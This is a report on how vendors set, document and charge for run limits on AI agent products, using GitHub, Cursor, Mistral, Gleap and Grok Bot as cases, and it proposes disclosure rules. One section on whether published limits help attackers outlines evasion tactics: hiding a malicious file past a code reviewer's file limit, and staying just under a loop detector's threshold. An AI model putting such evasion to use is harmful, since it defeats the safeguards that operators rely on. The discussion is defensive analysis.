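Official guidance on reporting is recent and voluntary. NIST, the US standards institute, invited comments until 31 March 2026 on NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark evaluations of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* acknowledges that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations are only beginning to emerge. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft's practices as voluntary.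 A vendor that publishes a score without stating the limits used in the test therefore doesn't violate any NIST requirement.

NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes agent evaluations from the general best-practice guidance on benchmarks it published in July. It says that many of the practices still apply to agents, but that agents raise further questions about reliability, harness design and sandbox configuration. For these, it refers evaluators to other documents, including NIST's draft and a protocol from METR. Readers can't yet assume that two published agent scores follow the same conventions, even if both testers followed official advice.

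### How a tighter limit can reverse a ranking

A vendor can test an agent under a higher limit than an operator later uses. Suppose two agents try the same 100 tasks. Agent A starts editing quickly but rarely solves anything after turn 30. Agent B reads more before editing and solves many of its tasks late. The table shows how many tasks each agent has solved by a given turn.

| Turn limit | Agent A | Agent B |
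|---|---|---|
| 15 | 30 | 10 |
| 30 | 50 | 35 |
| 50 | 54 | 52 |
| 100 | 56 | 70 |

In a test with a limit of 100 turns, Agent B solves 70 tasks and Agent A solves 56. An operator who chooses Agent B based on that result but allows only 30 turns will get 35 solved tasks, while Agent A would have solved 50. The published score is correct, but half of Agent B's successes came after turn 30. Raising the limit to 100 turns would recover them at a higher cost. In the earlier cost example with caching, a run that uses all 30 turns costs about $0.57, and one that uses all 100 costs $3.41.

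Results for the seven models in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* suggest that step limits can reverse model rankings in practice. Claude Opus 5.5 scored slightly higher than GPT-6 Astra but took far more steps. A limit of 100 steps would have ended most Opus runs early but let most Astra runs finish. Astra would then almost certainly have come first, unless the test gave credit for unfinished work.

Recorded runs can exaggerate the loss from a limit if the product tells the agent about that limit. Agents that had a countdown and the chance to retry solved more tasks under Gao and Peng's 75th-percentile cap than one would predict from their unrestricted runs. Agent B might also read less if the product told it that it had only 30 turns. An operator should therefore test both agents on a sample of its own tasks, with the limit and any countdown it plans to use.

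## What vendors say about the limits in finished agent products

An operator who buys a finished agent often can't choose its run limit, which determines when a task stops, because the vendor has built it in. Sometimes the operator can't even find out what the limit is. Vendors more often describe a usage allowance, which is the amount of use a plan includes per day, week or month. The allowance caps total use across tasks, and a single task may use a tenth of it or all of it.

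If a plan includes $20 of use per week and has no limit per run, an agent that gets stuck on Monday can spend the whole $20 before anything stops it. If only $3 is left on Friday, a task that is going well stops after spending $3. The stopping point depends on how much the customer has already used that week, not on the task.

As with the fleet of 200 agents, a limit on each run doesn't cap the total cost. Gleap, which sells customer-support software, lets customers cap the cost of one run at $1 or more, but warns that this doesn't protect them against a large number of runs. Replit, by contrast, describes monthly credits for its programming agent and lets Pro subscribers carry them over for two months. Customers can use the credits to plan their spending, but not to predict when a task will stop.

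### Run limits in five products

GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* covers the version of its programming assistant, Copilot, that works on remote machines. A separate guide covers the command-line version, Copilot CLI. Cursor is a code editor whose cloud agents also run remotely. *Limits and lifecycle*, from the French AI company Mistral, describes its programming agent, Vibe Code Web. In the table, "not found" means that the answer is not in the vendor's documentation discussed here.

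| Product and date of the information | Limit on one run | Can the customer change it? | What happens at the limit | Does the customer pay for a cut-off run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot cloud agent (June 2026) | 59 minutes | Only to a shorter time | The session times out | Not found; GitHub charges for tokens and machine time |
| Copilot CLI (July 2026) | None unless the customer sets one | Yes, in credits worth one cent each | The current response finishes, then the agent stops | Probably, including any excess |
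| Cursor cloud agents (June 2026) | Not found | The customer sets a spending limit, but not for each run | Not found for a run in progress | Probably; Cursor charges for tokens |
| Mistral Vibe Code Web (undated, written around a May 28 launch) | 24 hours, or 3 hours waiting for a reply | Not found; limits can depend on the plan | The session ends as "Timed out" | Not found |
| Gleap agents (undated) | $1 by default | Yes | The agent gets a warning at three-quarters of the limit | Probably, up to the cap |

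The limits differ so much that a two-hour task fits easily into one Mistral session but can't finish in one session of GitHub's cloud agent.

### What happens to unfinished work

GitHub advises customers to split complex work into smaller tasks that each fit within 59 minutes. Splitting adds some work because each session has to read the code again. For example, a job with 10 minutes of reading and 140 minutes of changes would take 150 minutes in a single session. Under the 59-minute limit, each session has 49 minutes left for changes, so the job needs three sessions and 170 minutes in total.

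The overview doesn't explain what happens to unfinished changes when the time runs out. It does describe the agent's steps as commits, which are saved versions of the code. Commits already pushed to the repository therefore probably survive, while other changes probably disappear with the temporary environment. Customers should test this inference before relying on it.

GitHub's limit may also no longer cover every session. In its November 2026 troubleshooting guide, GitHub writes that a stuck session on GitHub Actions, its service for automated jobs, will time out after an hour. The guide also mentions sessions in cloud sandboxes but gives no time limit for them. For a stuck session on GitHub Actions, GitHub suggests removing the agent from the task and assigning it again. Each reassignment presumably starts a new session with its own 59-minute limit, so a customer who reassigns the agent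 four times could allow almost five hours of work on one task.

Mistral gives the most complete account, listing "Completed", "Timed out" and "Error" as the three ways a session can end. In each case, Mistral deletes the files in the sandbox but leaves the branches, commits and pull requests (proposed changes to the code) on GitHub. The customer can still read the session's history but can't resume it. An operator should therefore tell the agent to commit and push its work regularly, since unpushed work may be lost at 24 hours.

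Mistral's "Timed out" label covers both the 24-hour limit and the three-hour wait for a reply, so it doesn't distinguish a task that may have been too big from one where nobody answered a question. There was also no cancel or stop button at launch, so a customer who noticed an agent repeating the same steps in its second hour might have had to let it run for another 22 hours.

In Copilot CLI, the customer decides whether to set a limit. According to GitHub's *Set AI credit session limits in Copilot CLI and SDK* (2026), the limit counts model calls, subagents and background work such as compaction. It applies to the whole session and does not restart with each message. When an interactive session reaches the limit, the user can raise it and continue from the same point, but an automated run ends.

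Like Anthropic's money budget, this limit lets a response in progress finish, so an agent can exceed it. GitHub expects the excess to be slight and recommends a limit above 30 credits, since most model calls cost more than 20. But the excess can be large relative to a low limit. If the limit is 30 credits and each call costs 21, the agent is still under the limit after the first call, and the second brings the total to 42, which is 40% over. With a limit of 500 credits ($5), one extra call of that size adds only about 4%.

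GitHub writes that the agent stops cleanly at the limit and notifies the user, but doesn't say whether the notification covers what the agent has done and what is still missing. Gleap's warning comes at three-quarters of the cap, or 75 cents by default, which gives its agents a better chance to stop properly because a quarter of the budget is left.

### Cursor limits restarts and spending, but apparently not runs

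Tech Dev Notes' *pages/cloud-agent.txt* (2026), a June copy of Cursor's main page on cloud agents, lists no maximum duration, number of turns or cost for a run. According to the page, customers will have to set a spending limit when they first use cloud agents.

User reports suggest that Cursor has no run limit, or only a very high one. In *Hard stop for long-running cloud agents*, a post on Cursor's forum, a customer described an automation that got stuck waiting for a response and ran for a whole weekend. Any unpublished time limit Cursor had then must have been longer than about two days. GitHub's limit would have ended the same run within an hour. In *Time or cost limit for Automations*, another customer wrote that the only protections were monthly spending limits and manual cancellation, and asked for a per-run limit, such as four hours or $20.

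A third report, *My cloud environment burned all my tokens in 48h*, describes agents that started a long scan after the customer had only opened links to connect a computer. Nobody has independently checked these accounts. People with ordinary runs have little reason to post, so the accounts are better evidence that very long runs can happen than of how often they happen.

Cursor limits some automatic restarts. According to Cursor's *Capabilities*, cloud agents try to repair a pull request when its automated tests fail, but stop after ten such follow-ups. They also skip the repair if the same test was already failing before the agent's change, or if a person has since added a commit. These rules are sensible because they stop the agent from repairing faults it didn't cause or interfering with somebody else's work, but they don't limit how long each attempt lasts.

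An agent can also subscribe to an event, such as a reply from a colleague, and sleep until it happens. A subscription lasts at most 180 days. An hourly timer could wake the agent up to 4,320 times in that period, which would cost $432 at ten cents each. The cost is lower if the agent recognises that the wait is over and cancels the subscription.

Customers can build part of the missing limit themselves. Cloud agents run hooks from the customer's repository, including one before each tool call, so a hook could count the calls and refuse any after the hundredth. The customer who reported the weekend run noted that Cursor's API can force an agent to stop. A scheduled script could use it to end every agent that has run for more than four hours. The script would have to run outside the agent's environment, or a stuck agent could delay it too.

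### Who pays for a run that the vendor cuts off

The cost of a timed-out session depends mostly on how the vendor charges. In July 2025, GitHub (2025) began charging one "premium request" per session of its cloud agent, however complex the task, so a session that timed out cost the same as one that succeeded. By June 2026, GitHub was charging for tokens and for minutes on GitHub Actions, so a session that ran for the full 59 minutes could be among the most expensive, even if it produced nothing. Neither GitHub's overview nor Mistral's page mentions a refund after a timeout.

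Cursor charges for tokens at the model's normal price. Cloud agents first draw on the usage included in a subscription, and the customer then pays extra for further usage at on-demand prices. In a forum thread started by FirefoxMetzger, *What is the pricing structure for using Cloud Agents?*, a Cursor employee first wrote that cloud agents didn't draw on the included usage, but later corrected this.

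The employee added that a cloud agent won't start unless the customer has about two dollars left under the spending limit. This minimum prevents runs that would hit the limit almost immediately, but it doesn't reserve enough money to finish. In the earlier cost example without caching, two dollars covers only 23 turns.

In the thread *Dear Cursor,* an unattributed reply, possibly from another Cursor employee, describes a firmer cap. A customer who turns off on-demand usage never pays more than the $20 subscription. Cloud agents require on-demand usage, so their users have to rely on the spending limit instead.

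A stuck agent that only waits costs little under these rules, because Cursor doesn't charge separately for the machine. That could change, since Cursor wrote in documentation from February 2026 that it would charge for machine time in the future. When customers on the forum asked whether the free machine time was temporary, the employee referred them to the current prices. If Cursor started charging by the hour, customers would pay for the time an agent spent waiting over a weekend.

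### The jump in Grok Bot's usage meter

Grok Bot is an agent from xAI that works on its own computer in the cloud. Subscribers get a weekly allowance, and the product shows what percentage they have used. On 1 November 2026, many of them found that this percentage had jumped.

IBTimes UK's *Grok Bot Users Say Limits Hit 100% Overnight* quotes several posts from Cursor's forum, where customers discuss Grok Bot because Cursor subscriptions also include it. One user had about half the allowance left around midnight and none by morning, although no tasks were running. Another user's meter went from 60% to 100% overnight. A third saw the meter move back and forth between 77% and 100%, and their team stopped working because nobody could tell how much was left.

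Musk replied to one complaint that the cost of serving Grok Bot was "unsustainably high relative to revenue". TechRadar's *Elon Musk says Grok Bot was throttled because costs were ‘unsustainably high’* takes this as confirmation that he deliberately cut the allowance. This is plausible, but Musk did not mention a cut or a new limit in that sentence.

IBTimes Australia's *Elon Musk Says Grok Bot Costs Are Unsustainably High* reports a second explanation from Grok's official account, which attributed the change partly to adjusted allowances and partly to a display error, since resolved, that had made readings too high. If the Grok chatbot wrote that reply, as it does many replies on X, it is weak evidence of what the company did. Under30CEO, citing another outlet, reports that a Cursor employee called the jump a fault that should not happen. This second-hand account doesn't rule out a cut at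 the same time.

The numbers fit a cut of about half. When a vendor halves an allowance, the percentage used doubles, and anyone at 50% or more goes to 100%. IBTimes Australia mentions a jump from 44% to 87% within 24 minutes, and TechRadar one from 35% to 78%. If these users did nothing in between, their new allowances were about 51% and 45% of the old ones. Reports of users who went from 50%, 60% or 70% to 100% also fit.

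But a fault that counted all usage twice would produce the same figures. A cut in the allowance also doesn't explain the meter that moved back and forth, or the user whose reading fell from 100% on Sunday to 52% on Monday. A cut combined with a display error seems the most likely explanation, but nobody outside the company can confirm it. A percentage rises both when usage goes up and when the allowance goes down, so customers who see only the percentage can't tell which has happened. They could have told if the meter had shown both their usage and the total allowance in tokens or dollars.

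It was unclear which products shared the allowance. IBTimes UK describes a pool shared with Grok and Cursor for people on a new subscription, while IBTimes Australia describes an allowance separate from other Grok usage. The two reports may describe different plans. Customers who had switched to the new subscription had to check their usage in Grok's dashboard, while other customers had to check theirs in Cursor's.

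### When the allowance runs out and the agent continues

An exhausted allowance doesn't always stop the agent. In the autumn, Cursor staff explained that when a customer reached 100% of the allowance, Grok Bot would continue by using the customer's Cursor credits, and then on-demand usage if the customer had enabled it. *Grok Bot gives no warning before weekly usage spills into paid On-Demand* describes a user who discovered the switch only by checking the dashboard later. Automatic top-ups in the Codex case similarly let the agent continue past its prepaid credit. Later, on 1 November, at least one Grok Bot user could no longer continue at 100%.

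In the thread *Grok Bot draining Cursor credit pool* (2026), a user called zayadur reported losing about $100 in credits while the weekly meter rose from 0% to 75%, before the allowance should have run out. A Cursor employee first said this was expected once the allowance was used up. After zayadur objected, the employee acknowledged that the credits had started to fall before the meter reached 100%, and suggested that other Cursor features had used them. zayadur replied that no other features had been in use.

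The cause isn't clear from the thread. Another user later wrote that Cursor had fixed the problem, but zayadur hadn't got the credits back. The employee's advice is still useful to anyone with a long-running bot. Setting the on-demand limit to zero prevents extra charges but doesn't protect existing credits, so the customer has to pause the bot before the meter reaches 100%. If the bot runs overnight, somebody has to be awake to pause it, or the customer has to accept losing the credits.

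Other vendors have had faulty meters and dealt with them more openly. Anthropic explained in an incident report, *Model usage attribution issues* (2025), that it had counted some use of its Sonnet model as use of the more expensive Opus. It announced a fix 88 minutes after its first notice and reset all users' limits. OpenAI has also acknowledged a fault that used up Codex allowances faster than expected, though its notice doesn't mention a reset. Customers couldn't have checked either correction themselves, but they knew that the meter had been wrong.

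### How customers learn that a limit has changed

GitHub announces changes in dated posts, but not always in advance. The change to one premium request per session took effect the day GitHub announced it. Few customers are likely to have minded, because it made the price simpler, but a business that had budgeted for the old price had no time to prepare. The credit limits in Copilot CLI are in public preview, and GitHub warns that they may change.

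Changes to Cursor's limits can be harder to follow. According to the June copy of its documentation, customers can run as many cloud agents in parallel as they want. In the forum thread *Clarification on Cloud Agent Limits (Simultaneous Agents vs Environments/Repos)*, Cursor staff put the limit at eight on the Pro plan. The customer who started the thread *Cloud Agents simultaneous limit* learned of the limit from an error message and couldn't find a number in the documentation. One reply in that thread describes a new limit of ten, and another describes a limit of eight that began in October.

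Small edits to help pages can also matter. On 21 August 2026, Cursor clarified on a help page that it measured Grok Bot usage on the customer's Cursor account, not on Grok. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Help* (2026), an independent log of such edits, recorded the change. A customer who had assumed that the two accounts had separate allowances would have noticed the clarification only by rereading the page or following a log like this one.

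When IBTimes Australia published its article, xAI had not announced a new allowance for Grok Bot, though Grok's account had already mentioned an adjustment. A customer planning the following week's work therefore didn't know whether to expect the old amount or half of it.

### How vendors probably choose their limits

Gleap is the only vendor in the table that gives a reason for its limit. It describes $1 as generous for most agents but deliberately low enough to catch a runaway. Readers have to infer the other vendors' reasons from their prices and limits.

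Pricing probably has a strong influence on these limits. When a customer pays a fixed amount, every extra minute costs the vendor money, so the vendor has a reason to limit runs or allowances. When the customer pays for tokens, a long run brings the vendor more revenue, so the customer wants the limit instead. This fits most of the cases. Grok Bot has a flat subscription price, and its allowance seems to have been cut when costs rose. Cursor charges for tokens and publishes no run limit, but asks customers to set a spending limit. GitHub was already charging for tokens when it introduced credit limits for customers in July 2026.

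Price can't be the whole explanation, because GitHub also enforces its 59-minute limit on customers who pay for both tokens and machine time. A limit one minute short of an hour looks like a safety margin below a technical boundary, such as a credential that expires after an hour, though GitHub doesn't confirm this. An older Cursor limit may have had another purpose. According to Apidog's *How to Continue When Cursor's 25 Tool Call Limit is Reached*, the editor used to stop after 25 tool calls and show a "Continue" button. This made sense when a person was sitting at the editor, but nobody is there to press the button when an agent works overnight in the cloud.

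Most of the other numbers are round, such as 24 hours, three hours, ten follow-ups and 180 days. Limits based on records of successful runs would probably be less regular, so vendors likely chose these numbers as backstops rather than as estimates of how long useful work takes.

GitHub's overview and Mistral's page don't report how long sessions usually last or what share of them time out, so a customer can't tell whether a 59-minute limit cuts off one session in a hundred or one in five. The share will depend heavily on the work. Most of the agents that wrote robot programs in the study discussed earlier had median sessions of under 12 minutes, while GPT-6 Astra could work on an open mathematical problem for about 20 hours. Customers can measure the share for their own tasks by counting the sessions that time out, but with Mistral's product they also have to check whether each of those sessions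 ran out of time or was waiting for an answer.

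## What vendors should disclose

Vendors already know their agents' run limits and could document them in half a page. Without that documentation, a customer may have to learn a limit by counting failed sessions. The eight disclosures proposed below are based on the decisions of four kinds of reader: an operator sizing a task, a buyer comparing products, a user waiting for a result, and an auditor investigating an incident. They are not taken from a law or a standard.

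### Four decisions that depend on the limit

An operator can't judge whether a task fits into one run with a limit of 100 steps unless the vendor defines a step and states whether subagents' steps count. If the task doesn't fit, the operator also needs to know whether 100 is a default they can raise or a hard maximum.

The buyer wants to know what finished work costs. When a vendor charges for cut-off runs, the customer pays for them on top of the runs that finish:

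Cost per finished run = c + L × x / (1 − x)

The total cost per finished run is c + L · x / (1 − x), where c is the average cost of a run that finishes, L is the average cost of a run that the limit cuts off, and x is the share of runs cut off. The fraction x / (1 − x) is the number of cut-off runs for every finished one. Suppose a run that finishes costs $2.00 with product A and $1.60 with product B, and a cut-off run costs $5 with either. If the limit cuts off 4% of A's runs and 20% of B's, the total cost per finished run is $2.21 for A and $2.85 for B. If B's vendor doesn't charge for cut-off runs, B's total falls to $1.60. The buyer can't make this comparison without knowing the share of runs cut off and whether the vendor charges for them.

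A user who asks an agent to cancel a flight and book another may have no flight if the run ends between the two steps. That user needs to know which step the agent completed and whom to contact, much more than the number of turns.

An auditor investigating a past failure needs to know which limits applied at the time. Suppose an agent pays 300 supplier invoices every night, and one morning 120 are still unpaid because the vendor lowered the limit from 400 turns to 200 the day before. The auditor can easily find the cause if the log names the limit that ended the run and the vendor keeps a dated list of changes. If the help page shows only the current limit, the auditor may conclude that it was always 200 and look for the fault elsewhere.

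| Item | What the vendor should state | Main reader |
|---|---|---|
| Unit and counting rule | What counts as one unit, and what restarts the count | Operator |
| Default and hard maximum | Both values, and who can change them | Operator |
| Subagents and retries | Whether they use the same count | Operator |
| Behaviour at the limit | What warning the agent gets, which work survives, what the user receives, and whether the run can resume | User, operator |
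| Charging | Whether the customer pays for cut-off runs and for any excess | Buyer |
| Share of runs cut off | The share for each type of task, with the period and the number of runs | Buyer, operator |
| Reason for the number | Records of past runs, a technical boundary or cost | Operator |
| Date and notice of changes | When the limit took effect, earlier values, and how far ahead the vendor announces changes | Auditor, operator |

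Vendors should disclose the reason for a limit as well as the number, because the reason affects what the operator can do about it. If the limit reflects a technical boundary, asking for more time is probably pointless. If the vendor chose it to control costs, a customer who pays more may get a higher one. If it comes from past runs, the operator should ask which tasks those runs included.

The share of runs cut off at the limit can be misleading by itself. It may be low because customers have learned to split their work to fit, or because the agent gives up shortly before the limit and ends with a normal message. Vendors should also disclose the share of runs that ended with unfinished work for any reason, and the 90th percentile length of finished runs. If the limit is 59 minutes and the 90th percentile is 57, the limit is probably affecting how the work is done, even if few runs reach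 it.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a binding duty to disclose, but only for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 13*, vendors ("providers") must supply instructions for use that cover the system's "capabilities and limitations of performance". The instructions must also describe the human oversight measures and, where relevant, how operators ("deployers") can collect and interpret the logs.

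The article doesn't mention run limits, but it is reasonable to read it as covering some of them. An agent that always stops after 200 of 500 applications has a limitation of performance in the ordinary sense of the words, because the deployer doesn't get a usable result. A provider could object that the article goes on to list accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and that a run limit is only a setting. This objection is fairly good for a default that the deployer can change, but weak for a hard maximum. Deployers can avoid relying on either reading by asking for the limit to be stated in the contract.

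Article 13 also covers changes to the system, but only those the provider had planned by the initial conformity assessment, which checks that a system meets the Act's requirements. A provider that halves a limit because costs have risen probably did not plan the change by then.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system can interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure, so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". Oversight must also be in proportion to the system's risks and autonomy. The article doesn't mention run limits either, and its safe state applies when a person intervenes, not when a timer runs out. But a provider that has built a safe way to stop can use it in both cases. It would be odd for a recruitment agent to save its work when somebody presses the button but not when its time runs out.

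The Act helps the auditor more directly by requiring record-keeping. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, providers of high-risk systems must keep automatic logs for at least six months. An auditor who starts later than that may find no logs. Logs also explain why an agent was cut off only if they include the limit that stopped it.

These high-risk duties do not apply yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*, the duty to inform deployers starts on 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for the regulated products in Annex I. Agents have no separate category, but the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the rules for AI systems and general-purpose models cover them. It describes the Commission's thinking on agents as "only preliminary". An ordinary coding agent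 is unlikely to be high-risk, so its vendor would probably have none of the duties above.

One transparency duty applies to many more agents. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to design AI systems so that people know when they are interacting with one, according to the European Commission. A vendor can meet this duty without disclosing any limits it sets on its agent.

### What official and industry guidance advises

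Singapore has the most detailed official advice on agents. Its technology and media regulator, IMDA, published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. Following the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do (Conventus Law, *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*). The addendum on securing agents from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency is also voluntary, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026).

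The "Agent limits" section of IMDA's guidance covers the tools an agent can use, its freedom to plan its own work and the systems it can affect. IMDA does not recommend a general limit on turns or steps, or ask vendors to publish one. Its closest advice is to use rate limits "to prevent excessive tool use" and to set alerts for agents that make "too many repeated tool calls" within a given time. IMDA also wants employees to learn that agents can get stuck in loops after errors.

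Several other recommendations are hard to follow without the vendor's help. IMDA advises organisations to require vendors to disclose "agent capabilities and data handling practices", and to consider restricting the agent's use if security and control features are lacking. It lists limited insight into a vendor's agent as a factor that raises risk. It also recommends a review when a model or tool changes, and when performance gets worse. If a vendor lowers a limit without telling the operator, the operator can start this review only after tasks have begun to fail.

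The framework's case studies show that companies do set run limits, though the descriptions leave out much of what an operator would need:

- Cyber Sierra's agent answers security questionnaires. If an answer fails two kinds of check after three iterations, the system ends the attempt. The case study doesn't include how often this happens or what the customer then receives.
- Ant International's agent builder tells users when an agent retries a step, and ends the workflow after a set number of failed attempts. The number is missing.
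- Terminal 3 uses an agent for its monthly payroll. Before each run, the head of human resources declares a maximum for the bank transfer, calculated as base salaries plus a margin. Special hardware blocks anything outside the approved scope and records the attempt.

Terminal 3's payment maximum is the best model for disclosure, although it limits money paid out rather than the length of a run. The people responsible know the number and how the company arrived at it, and an auditor can later find the blocked attempts. Another company in the framework, Workday, gives users of its HR agents factsheets that list what each agent can and cannot do. A run limit would add two or three lines to such a factsheet.

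OWASP writes for the people who build agents. Y-Security's *AI Agent Security Cheat Sheet*, a copy of OWASP's advice, recommends expiry dates and size limits for an agent's memory. Bhavsar, Branconier and colleagues report in *OWASP ASI02* that OWASP calls repeated tool use "loop amplification". Open Security Architecture, which publishes design patterns for secure systems, is more specific about run limits. Its pattern for agents includes a token budget, a cap on API calls per session, a maximum execution time and a cut-off for excessive cost. This list can help a vendor decide which limits to build, but a customer still has to find out which ones the vendor chose.

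NIST's voluntary draft covers benchmark tests, not the limits in a product that customers use every day.

### Whether published limits help attackers

Publishing a ceiling gives attackers little help, though vendors may worry that they will exploit it. An attacker who knows that a run can cost at most five dollars still can't make it cost six, and anyone with an account can discover the limit by letting an agent run until it stops. Publishing a detection threshold is riskier because an attacker who knows the threshold can stay below it. If a detector stops an agent after five identical calls, an attacker can design a web page that provokes four and then a slightly different one.

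Disclosing a limit does make one kind of attack easier. Suppose an agent reviews code changes for security flaws and stops after 200 files. Someone who knows this can submit 250 files and put the malicious one at the end. Keeping the number secret is poor protection, since the attacker can submit 5,000 files instead. It is much safer for the product to mark the remaining files as unreviewed and block the change until somebody has checked them. If the vendor discloses that behaviour, customers can verify it.

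At least one large vendor already publishes information that would help an attacker more than a turn limit would. Microsoft compared an agent security toolkit of its own with an OWASP list of risks and rated its protection against several as partial. One was overload, for which the toolkit has limits on tokens, calls and time. Microsoft also wrote that the toolkit detects prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in text that the agent reads) by matching patterns, without analysing the meaning. Microsoft's example doesn't prove that publishing weaknesses is harmless, but customers can fill a gap only if they know about it.

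### Changing numbers, misleading averages and trade secrets

Vendors should date the limits they publish, because limits can change often. The vendor's software already contains the current value, so publishing it automatically should take little work. A list of old values lets an auditor find the one that applied on a given day. Customers most need notice when a limit falls, because tasks that used to finish may no longer do so. Customers who pay for usage also need notice when a limit rises, because a stuck agent can then cost them more. During an attack or an outage, a vendor may have to lower a limit immediately, and should then announce the change within a day.

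Averages are a harder problem. The invented figures below show how many runs the limit cut off in two products.

| Type of task | Product X | Product Y |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes | 9 of 900 (1%) | 4 of 500 (0.8%) |
| Migrations to a new framework | 41 of 100 (41%) | 150 of 500 (30%) |
| All runs | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 154 of 1,000 (15.4%) |

Product Y has the lower share for both types of task, but its overall share is three times as high because its customers give it more migrations. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. A buyer who saw only the overall shares would choose the wrong product, so vendors should publish the share for each type of task. Vendors may still classify the same task differently, for example as a "migration" or a "bug fix". Publishing a typical size for each type, such as the median number of changed files, would make the figures easier to compare.

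A vendor may also regard cut-off rates as commercial secrets. This concern is partly legitimate, because exact run counts show competitors how much business a vendor has, and a category with only one large customer could reveal that customer's work. A vendor can avoid both problems by publishing ranges, such as "under 1%" or "5 to 20%", and by leaving out small categories. A high rate may still make the product look bad, but buyers need to know it because they have to pay for the cut-off runs or do the work again.

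Most users probably won't read these disclosures, and they don't have to. Buyers, product reviewers and customers' own software can use the details, which answers the last objection, that nobody will read them. Someone even kept a log of small edits to Cursor's help pages. An ordinary user needs one or two sentences when the run ends. On a related point, IMDA tells organisations to declare in the interface itself, and not only in separate documentation, that a user is dealing with an agent.

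### What can stay out of public view

Since ceilings mostly still work when attackers know them and detection thresholds often don't, a vendor can divide the information into three levels.

| Who gets it | What they get |
|---|---|
| Everyone | Counting rules, default and hard maximum, behaviour at the limit, charging, dated changes, and ranges for the share of runs cut off |
| Business customers, under a confidentiality agreement | Exact shares by type of task, and the thresholds of stall detectors that can end their runs |
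| Auditors and incident investigators | Thresholds for detecting abuse, and the complete logs and settings for the runs in question |

Every customer should also be able to see which limit ended each of its own runs. The middle level of disclosure needs a contract beyond an ordinary subscription, which an attacker can buy for $20. The AI Act makes a comparable distinction in Article 13, which requires information for deployers but not for the general public.

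A vendor could call everything sensitive. To prevent this, its public statement should mention every control that can end a run, even if the threshold is confidential. Customers who know that a loop detector exists can ask about it when a run stops early, instead of blaming the model or the prompt. The vendor should also be able to explain how an attacker would use any number it withholds, which would usually be difficult for a hard maximum of 400 turns.

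### A model statement

The following statement for an invented coding agent covers all eight items in about 150 words.

> **Larkfield Coder run limits since 1 June 2026**
>
> A turn is one model response with all its tool calls. Runs stop after 120 turns by default, because 95% of successful test runs finished within that limit. You can allow up to 400 turns per task, including turns after a run is resumed. Turns used by subagents and automatic retries count toward the limit, but waiting for your reply doesn't. With five turns left, the agent stops editing, commits its work to a separate branch and lists what is finished, unfinished and uncertain. We label the run "limit reached", and you can resume it. You pay for all tokens, including those in cut-off runs. Across 41,000 runs from July to September, the default limit cut off 2% of bug fixes, 6% of new features and 23% of migrations. A loop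 detector may stop runs earlier, and business customers can ask for its threshold. We announce changes 14 days ahead, or within 24 hours in emergencies, and keep old versions online.

An operator planning a migration can see from the vendor's statement that the default step limit is risky, and can raise it or split the work before starting. The statement also shows that the vendor based the limit on successful test runs. If the tests included few migrations, the limit is a poor guide for them, so buyers have good reason to ask how many were included.

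### How a buyer can check the statement

A buyer can check most of the statement in a day or two, using a copy of a code repository that nobody needs.

1. Set the limit to 10 turns and give the agent a job that is far too long, such as rewriting the comments in 500 files. The log should show ten model responses, probably with more than ten tool calls. If the run ends at the tenth tool call, the vendor has described the unit wrongly.
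2. Compare the agent's final list with the files on the branch. The agent should have made no edits in the last five turns, and the run should carry the promised label.
3. Resume the run, this time asking for a subagent, and check that its turns count. Then try to set a limit of 401, which the software should refuse.
4. Compare the charge for the cut-off run with the tokens in the log.
5. Run 30 of your own tasks of one type with the default limit. If the true cut-off share for new features is 6%, six or more cut-offs in 30 runs would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. Your tasks are then probably larger than the vendor's, or the figure is wrong. A good result proves less, because a sample of 30 without any cut-offs is still compatible with a true share of almost 10%.
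6. Find a copy of the statement from a few months ago in a web archive. Every difference from the current one should appear in the vendor's list of changes.

The buyer can't check why the vendor chose 120 turns, or what share of other customers' runs were cut off. An auditor would need access to the vendor's records to check either.
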